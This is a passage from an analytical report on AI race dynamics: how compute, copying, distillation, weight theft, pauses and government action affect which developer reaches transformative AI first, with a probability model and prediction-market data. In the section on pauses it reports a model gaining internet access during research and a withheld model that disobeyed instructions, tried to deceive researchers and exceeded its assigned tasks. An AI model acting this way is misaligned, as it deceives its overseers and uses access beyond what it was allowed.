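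A developer with twice its rival's compute already has a lead of about three months, so Kokotajlo's argument makes a modest compute advantage look much more important at the fast end of his range. The argument applies equally to a smaller developer that gets ahead by automating first. But it depends on leads lasting about as many months as they do now while everything else speeds up. If AI also helps rivals copy new methods 100 times faster, a thirty-year lead shrinks to four months, and a three-month lead today might shrink to a day. To benefit, the leader would have to prevent its rivals from getting its methods and best models for those few months.

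## What can shorten or end a lead?

A lead usually shrinks because rivals copy what the leader did. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 11 months behind if it relied only on its chips, but copying probably cuts that to between four and seven months. Secrecy helps the leader, because rivals find it harder to copy a model they can't use. A leader can also lose time by pausing, as OpenAI did in 2026, though only for days or weeks. A government could impose a longer delay, and two rivals could pool their chips.

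### Copying methods and hiring staff

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Many Chinese companies are in roughly this position. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

A smaller developer could try to find better methods than the leader's. It has a strong reason to save compute, and a risky idea that fails wastes less money in a small training run than in a large one. But Epoch AI doesn't expect smaller developers to innovate faster, because testing ideas takes compute and the richest companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly twice what DeepSeek pays even after adjusting for lower prices in China.

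Copying is easier than inventing, partly because a rival's success proves that an idea works. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made little information public. Researchers who change employer can speed up copying, since they know which experiments worked and which failed.

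Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a model with it. If that took three months, the leader would have three more months to improve. Leaders also hire people from smaller developers and copy their methods, especially when those methods are published. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods and new staff alone could close a tenfold gap.

### Training on the leader's answers

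A rival can also put many questions to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers. The industry usually calls this distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing it with Claude. Google has complained about it too, and Fast Company Middle East reported an allegation that one actor had prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times.

Training a model on a stronger model's answers doesn't take much data. Researchers can pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 with around 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text), and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a small model can learn only part of that ability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. Of two smaller models trained on R1's answers, one scored 72.6%, and the other, with about a twentieth as many parameters as the first, scored 28.9%.

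Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. The distilled model may also do well on popular benchmarks but less well elsewhere. A rival would probably still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to match the leader's reasoning across many kinds of task.

Distillation is hard for outsiders to prove. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry suggested Z.ai had trained its model GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the suggestion is right, Z.ai still did not copy most of what those models could do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old.

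### Stealing the model

A thief who took the leader's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have the model without having to train it, and the leader would lose its advantage in that model. The thief would still need chips to run it and might not know how to build the next one, so a theft a year before transformative AI would affect the race less than a theft in the final month before it.

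*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between 2020 and 2024. In this role-playing game, teams act as governments and AI companies racing to build transformative AI. Theft of model weights or secret methods was among the most common events, and teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time.

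These games are weak evidence about real companies because the lessons come from the recollections of three people who ran them, and players face no real consequences for stealing a model. But the games suggest that people who think hard about an AI race see theft as an obvious move for whoever is behind.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the lag between these models and the best closed ones shows roughly how long a capability stays with a few companies. The table gives several estimates of this lag. The two from July come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and from CAISI. The others come from *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on the subject.

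| What was compared | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (ECI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability (ECI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| General ability of GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

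In AISI's tests on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. During most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

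AISI warns that its results show nothing about other capabilities. They also don't show whether open models will soon match the large jump in cyber skills that two closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, which gives some reason to doubt that they will, but the two organisations used different tests.

The four-month estimate for general ability may be too low. Epoch AI found that the average gap since January 2026 was 8 ECI points, or nearly seven months at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would turn four months into nearly eight. However, the private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often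 run open models through outside providers, some of which may run them badly.

The lag also depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, separates how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on April 20, 2026, a level the frontier had passed five months earlier. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew from 6 points to nearly 8. The release left the first measure at five months but lengthened the second, which is a forecast.

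These lags are longer than one top developer's lead over the next, which is often a few weeks. They matter more for the leader's income. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's growth. Mozilla's technology chief said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. If customers switch to such models, the leader has less money for its next chips.

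### Why the biggest spenders can stay ahead

Capabilities can spread quickly without changing who is first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h turns money into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Both improve over time because chips get cheaper and methods get better. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

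This progress has two effects. It makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets developers get better performance from the same budget, so the largest investors can reach levels no one has reached before (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every year. A developer with $500 million can afford it after one year, and a developer with $125 million after three. But by then the larger developer can afford what would have cost $4 billion at the start. The smaller developer will need another two years to reach that point, so both have improved but the lead is still two years.

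Pilz and colleagues discuss several things that would change this result. If a task has a ceiling, as recognising handwritten digits does, the leader soon can't improve much and others catch up. The largest investors can extend their lead by raising their budgets faster than everyone else or by keeping their best methods secret. If they instead publish their models' weights, smaller developers get the capability without paying to train a model themselves.

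Evidence since 2023 mostly fits the model when developers' compute budgets are very different. According to Epoch AI, every AI model at the frontier of the ECI since then has come from the United States, where developers have far more compute. Chinese models have been 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14. The model is much less informative about close rivals such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

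The lag is also shorter than the 11 months that a tenfold compute gap implies if effective compute grows 12-fold a year. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 2.3x, and a seven-month lag to 4.3x. Copying and more efficient methods would then have made up for the rest of the tenfold gap, a factor of roughly two to four. This rough calculation agrees with Epoch AI's guess about distillation.

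### Pauses and withheld releases

A leader can also lose time by choosing to pause. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet during research. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on October 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

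OpenAI also withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but that in internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a report that it had failed to meet safety standards. *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (the-geek.ru, 2026) dates the release of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to November 17, 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra was due, depending on the planned day in October.

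The table compares these delays with the leads that OpenAI's compute gave it at the end of 2025.

| Delay | Length | Share of its 1.8-month lead over Anthropic | Share of its 5-month lead over SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September training pause | 11 days | 20% | 7% |
| Summer pause in some training | 14 days | 26% | 9% |
| GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 17–47 days | 31–86% | 11–31% |

Adding the rows together would be wrong because the September pause may have been one reason for the late release. OpenAI might also have always planned to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company loses less research time by withholding a model than by pausing, because it keeps what it learned from building the model. The September pause was unusually broad because OpenAI's researchers also could not use their best models for other work.

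By December, OpenAI was training again and had a model that matched Anthropic's best on the ECI, so these delays hadn't put it far behind. But it may have to stop again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the fixes.

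Anthropic also lost time when it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It still set a new ECI record in November.

A short pause would set a developer back further if AI research sped up. If progress were ten times as fast as now, a developer that stopped for 11 days would miss as much progress as it now makes in almost four months, and a rival that kept going could easily pass it.

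Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the policy Anthropic adopted in February, it would now stop development for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead. Its leads in 2026 were mostly too short to count as significant. The summer pause shows that it will sometimes stop part of its training anyway. But if Anthropic follows this policy, a large lead would make it more likely to slow down, and so less likely to stay ahead.

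### Governments, power and pooled projects

Governments can slow one developer or all of them. Pilz and colleagues suggest governments could require tests for dangerous capabilities before a company releases a very large model. Tests that took two months and applied only to the largest training runs could erase a two-month lead. If every frontier developer had to have its models tested, the order of developers would probably stay the same.

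Some politicians argue that safety rules would hand the lead to another country. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) replies that no country can keep such a lead for long, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because scores also converge when a test gets too easy. The seven-month average lag on the ECI hasn't disappeared, and seven months could matter a lot in a fast takeoff. Abiri also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, but admits that much of the research concerns environmental rules.

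Export controls favour American developers by making chips harder for Chinese companies to get. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years. After that, the gap depends on smuggling, rented chips and how quickly China's own chips improve.

A shortage of electricity would hurt a leader most if it affected only the leader. Suppose OpenAI's new data centres had opened three months late while Anthropic's compute kept growing fourfold a year. Anthropic's compute would have grown 1.41-fold in those months, and OpenAI's advantage would have fallen from 1.46x to about 1.03x. If nobody could get more power, the ratio would stay the same and rivals would take longer to catch up. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, could have a similar effect. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, disruptions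 to the chip supply slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

Rivals could also overtake the leader by combining. If DeepMind and Anthropic had pooled their compute at the end of 2025, they would have had 2.77 million H100-equivalents, or 1.6 times as much as OpenAI. That advantage corresponds to a lead of about 2.2 months. They would have lost some of that lead while reorganising. After Google merged its own two laboratories, it needed eight months to produce the first Gemini model.

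Companies probably wouldn't pool their work without pressure. In the games, they usually cooperated only when a government stepped in, by partnering with them in the United States or nationalising them in China. Even when teams agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other and often resorted to deception. Sometimes the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system.

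### Keeping a lead secret

Developers have become much more secretive as competition has grown. OpenAI described the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019, but gave almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. By then, according to Pilz and colleagues, efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

A developer can further protect its lead by using its best model only internally. Rivals then can't train on the model's answers, a practice called distillation, and may not know that its methods work. Outsiders would underestimate the lead because they see only released models. The developer can also use the model to speed up its own research. Epoch AI thinks leading companies could keep their most powerful models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, which would make distillation much harder.

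A company can't sell a model it keeps to itself, though, and Anthropic needs revenue to pay for its compute. It could withhold its best model and sell the second best, as long as the second best was good enough to stop customers from leaving.

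## How likely is the compute leader to be first?

A developer with twice as much compute as each of four otherwise equal rivals has roughly a 30–40% chance of reaching transformative AI first. It is more likely to be first than any single rival, but one of the four will probably beat it. With ten times as much compute as each rival, its chance rises to between 60% and just over 90%. These figures come from a simple model in which luck can offset the lead time gained from extra compute, and they depend heavily on how much luck there is.

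### A simple model of the race

Suppose five developers are trying to build transformative AI. Each one's finishing date follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ months, so a developer finishes within σ months of its expected date about two thirds of the time. The five expected dates are the same, except that extra compute brings one developer's forward by L months. Everything else, such as research ideas, failed training runs and pauses, counts as luck, and each developer's luck is independent of the others'. The leader's probability of finishing first is then:

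P = ∫ φ(z) × Φ(z + L/σ)^4 dz

Here z is the leader's luck, measured in standard deviations, and φ(z) is its probability density. For a given z, Φ(z + L/σ) is the probability that one particular rival finishes later than the leader. The fourth power gives the probability that all four rivals do, and the integral averages that probability over all values of z.

For example, suppose the leader has a 3-month lead over four rivals and the standard deviation is 4 months. If the leader has average luck (z = 0), each rival has a 77% chance of finishing later, and there is a 36% chance that all four finish later. Averaged over the full range of the leader's luck, its chance of finishing first is 41%.

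The table gives the leader's chance for several leads. The compute column uses the earlier assumption that effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

| Lead | Compute advantage | Chance if σ = 4 months | Chance if σ = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 20% | 20% |
| 1.8 months | 1.46x | 32% | 26% |
| 3 months | About 2x | 41% | 30% |
| 5 months | 2.8x | 57% | 37% |
| 11 months | About 10x | 92% | 61% |

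With a 3-month lead and σ = 4, the leader beats any particular rival 70% of the time. Each of the four rivals has just under a 15% chance of being first, so the leader is almost three times as likely to be first as any one of them. But there is a 59% chance that one of the four will be first.

To have a better than even chance of beating four rivals, the leader needs a lead about as long as the standard deviation, σ. That takes 2.3 times as much compute if σ is 4 months and 5.4 times as much if it is 8. A 10x advantage is enough as long as σ is below about 11 months. So a 2x advantage makes a developer the favourite, but unless σ is known precisely, the developer would need closer to 10x to be called the likely winner.

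No developer has recently had even a 2x compute advantage over all the others. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's compute gave it leads ranging from half a month over DeepMind to 5 months over SpaceXAI. With those leads and σ = 4, OpenAI has a 34% chance of being first and DeepMind has 29%. With σ = 8, OpenAI's chance falls to 27%, not much better than the 20% it would have with no advantage.

### How much luck is there?

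Past gaps between developers give a rough estimate of σ. If five developers have the same expected date, the first finishes about 0.67σ ahead of the second on average. On the four dates compared earlier, between December 2025 and September 2026, the developer with the highest ECI score led the next one by three weeks to 1.7 months, and by 1.3 months on average. That implies a σ of only about 2 months, in which case a developer with a 3-month lead would finish first 65% of the time.

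The whole field was more spread out than the top two. At the end of 2025, the other developers trailed OpenAI on the ECI by between 1.7 months (DeepMind) and about 19 months (Meta), and the standard deviation of the five developers' positions was 7.5 months. Subtracting the part of each gap that compute explains reduces the standard deviation only to 6.7 months. By July 2026, Meta had caught up with DeepMind, and the same calculation gives 3.1 months.

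These are gaps between existing models, and transformative AI may be years away. On October 26, 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030. If luck shifts each developer's date by an independent random amount every year, with a standard deviation of 4 months, the standard deviation after four years is 8 months (4 × √4), but copying limits how far developers drift apart. A σ of 4 to 8 months therefore seems more reasonable than 2 for a finish several years away.

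One year has already been enough for a clear favourite to lose. In November 2024, the prediction market Kalshi opened betting on which AI model would be the best at the end of 2025. According to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, ChatGPT was widely expected to win at first. For two weeks in March 2025, traders favoured xAI's Grok, giving it a 35% chance, but Google's Gemini won.

The 92% in the table is probably too high, because a normal distribution makes very large surprises extremely rare. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unexpected discovery decides the race, and that each of the five developers is equally likely to make it. The leader's chance of being first then falls from 92% to 78% with a large compute advantage, but only from 41% to 37% with a small one.

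### What would change the odds

A delay that hits all five developers equally, such as a chip shortage that sets each back by a year, doesn't affect who finishes first. So σ should include only the luck that developers don't share. If each developer's finish date has a standard deviation of 8 months but three quarters of the variance is shared, the remaining standard deviation is 4 months, and a developer with a 3-month lead finishes first 41% of the time instead of 30%.

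Shared delays have become more plausible. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz covered a second essay by Dario Amodei on pacing the frontier, which listed five things AI legislation should include. OpenAI had suggested tracking progress by measuring how well its base models predict text. But a government cap on model capabilities wouldn't delay all developers equally, because rivals could catch up while the leader waited at the cap.

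The number of serious rivals matters about as much as a doubling of compute. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have held the ECI record since GPT-4 came out. If the race is between those three, a developer with no advantage has a 33% chance of being first, and one with a 3-month lead has a 56% chance if σ is 4 months or 44% if it is 8. With a single rival, the same lead raises those chances to 70% and 60%. A developer with twice the compute could therefore become the likely winner without buying more chips if some of its competitors gave up.

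Automated research could lengthen the compute leader's lead. In the earlier calculations, a developer with twice the compute was five to nine months ahead if it also automated first. A lead that long gives it a 57–84% chance of being first with σ = 4 and a 37–53% chance with σ = 8. But the timing of automation is partly luck, so σ should be larger too.

### The single leader in *AI 2027*

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads its competitors by 3 to 9 months. By the lead-time formula, OpenBrain would need 1.9 to 6.4 times as much compute as its competitors to get that lead through compute alone. A 3-month lead is too short to make it the likely winner against four rivals. A 9-month lead would give it an 84% or 53% chance of being first, depending on σ.

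In August 2026, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained the choice on AXRP. The team began writing in early 2024, when he recalls that OpenAI was probably ahead, and they assumed by default that it would stay ahead. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing the number of leading companies would have affected the whole story, so they didn't change it. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. He said that if they could have guessed that compute wouldn't be very concentrated, they should have been able to guess that the race would be close.

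He attributes OpenAI's early lead mostly to its head start in using much more compute than other companies. His reasoning fits the model, in which a developer with 1.1 times its nearest rival's compute is barely a favourite. But he admits that this explanation is easy to give in hindsight.

Lifland also thinks that if a government picks a favourite company and uses its AI for everything, that company could probably crush competitors whose systems are nearly as good. The model doesn't include this possibility, and the favoured company might not be the one with the most chips.

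### FutureSearch's bet on Anthropic

Around the start of 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch, which helped with the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, tried to predict which company would have the best AI systems at the end of the year. Its *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five developers on five criteria.

| Developer | Models | Data | Compute | Talent | Research automation | Average rank |
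|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and research automation, so it picked Anthropic even though Google had the best average. It expected the winner to be the company whose coding agents did most to speed up its own research. It predicted that a lack of data and compute wouldn't slow Anthropic down much.

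The compute column looks wrong in hindsight. It ranks xAI second and OpenAI fourth, partly because FutureSearch gave credit for owning chips and for planned expansion, while noting that OpenAI and Anthropic relied on "other people's compute". Epoch AI's later estimates of the compute each developer was actually using in December 2025 rank OpenAI first, DeepMind second, Anthropic third, Meta fourth and xAI last. With those ranks, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI tie with an average of 2.2, so the inputs don't favour any of the three. Anthropic's success in 2026 is also weaker evidence that talent can overcome a shortage of chips, because its shortage was smaller than FutureSearch thought.

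The prediction has held up fairly well. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models are tied for first on the ECI. Anthropic was third on the ECI at the end of 2025, so the prediction didn't simply pick the developer that was leading at the time.

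Different developers lead on other measures. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. It also reports that Astra is bad at software engineering and describes Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Google leads on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer. FutureSearch never said which measure would settle its forecast, so supporters of Anthropic and OpenAI can each claim that their company led that year.

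Transformative AI still looks some way off, whichever developer is ahead. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### What forecasters and traders expect

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price is roughly the probability that traders give the event. Traders bet most of the money on which company will have the top model on a particular day. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives prices for the end of November from the prediction market Polymarket. Prices for the end of the year come from Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* and, for coding, from Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, which displays a Kalshi contract.

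Fewer people forecast who will build AGI first. The main question is on Metaculus, where nobody stakes money. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed* shows that question's forecasts from June. Manifold, where people bet play money, has a market called *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*

| Question | Date | Leading answers | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
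| Best model, end of November 2026 (Polymarket) | November 24, 2026 | Google 97.25%, Anthropic 1.45% | First place on Arena's text leaderboard |
| Best model, end of 2026 (Polymarket) | June 14, 2026 | Anthropic 67%, Google 15%, OpenAI 11% | The top model at year-end; the monthly versions use Arena |
| Best coding model, end of 2026 (Kalshi) | June 10, 2026 | Anthropic 62%, OpenAI 31%, Google 6% | LiveBench's coding average on December 31 |
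| First AGI (Metaculus) | June 7, 2026 | Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6% | Which company develops the first AGI |
| First to reveal human-level AGI (Manifold) | November 2025 | OpenAI 29%, DeepMind 24%, Anthropic 12% | First public reveal, or most progress if nobody succeeds by 2030 |

The 97% for Google is weak evidence about transformative AI. Traders were predicting a leaderboard only one week ahead, when Google's models already held the top three places. The leaderboard also measures which answers people like, and that can differ a lot from what a model can do. In the 15 months to October 2026, Anthropic won Polymarket's monthly contest eight times, Google seven times and OpenAI never, although OpenAI held the ECI record for most of that period.

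Even the year-end prices went out of date quickly. In June, traders thought Anthropic was more than four times as likely as Google to have the best model at the end of the year. By late November, Google had won the October market and was almost certain to win November's. The June price was never very reliable, because people had traded only $11,618 on the year-end question, compared with over $22 million on which company would lead at the end of June.

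Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) comes closest to asking who will reach transformative AI first, though AGI may arrive well before AI transforms the world. Forecasters gave Alphabet a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026 Anthropic had gained 8 percentage points and moved into second place. Alphabet had lost less than 2, even though its best model was then well behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Forecasters apparently give more weight to Alphabet's money and chips than to who currently has the best model.

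The respondents still think Alphabet probably won't be first. They give it a 33% chance, close to the model's 32% for a developer with 1.46 times its rivals' compute when σ is 4 months. This agreement is only weak evidence for the model, because only 78 people had answered and their reasons may have little to do with compute.

The Manifold market has a different favourite, possibly because it is about who will reveal AGI first. The Information reported that two other Manifold markets, on who would develop it first, favoured DeepMind. Both could be right if Google builds AGI first but OpenAI is quicker to announce it.

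The same market puts the chance that a developer outside the model's five is first at about 20%, including 9% for a government or group of governments. If that is right, every probability in the model should be reduced by a fifth, and the chance that the developer with twice the compute is first falls from 41% to 33%.
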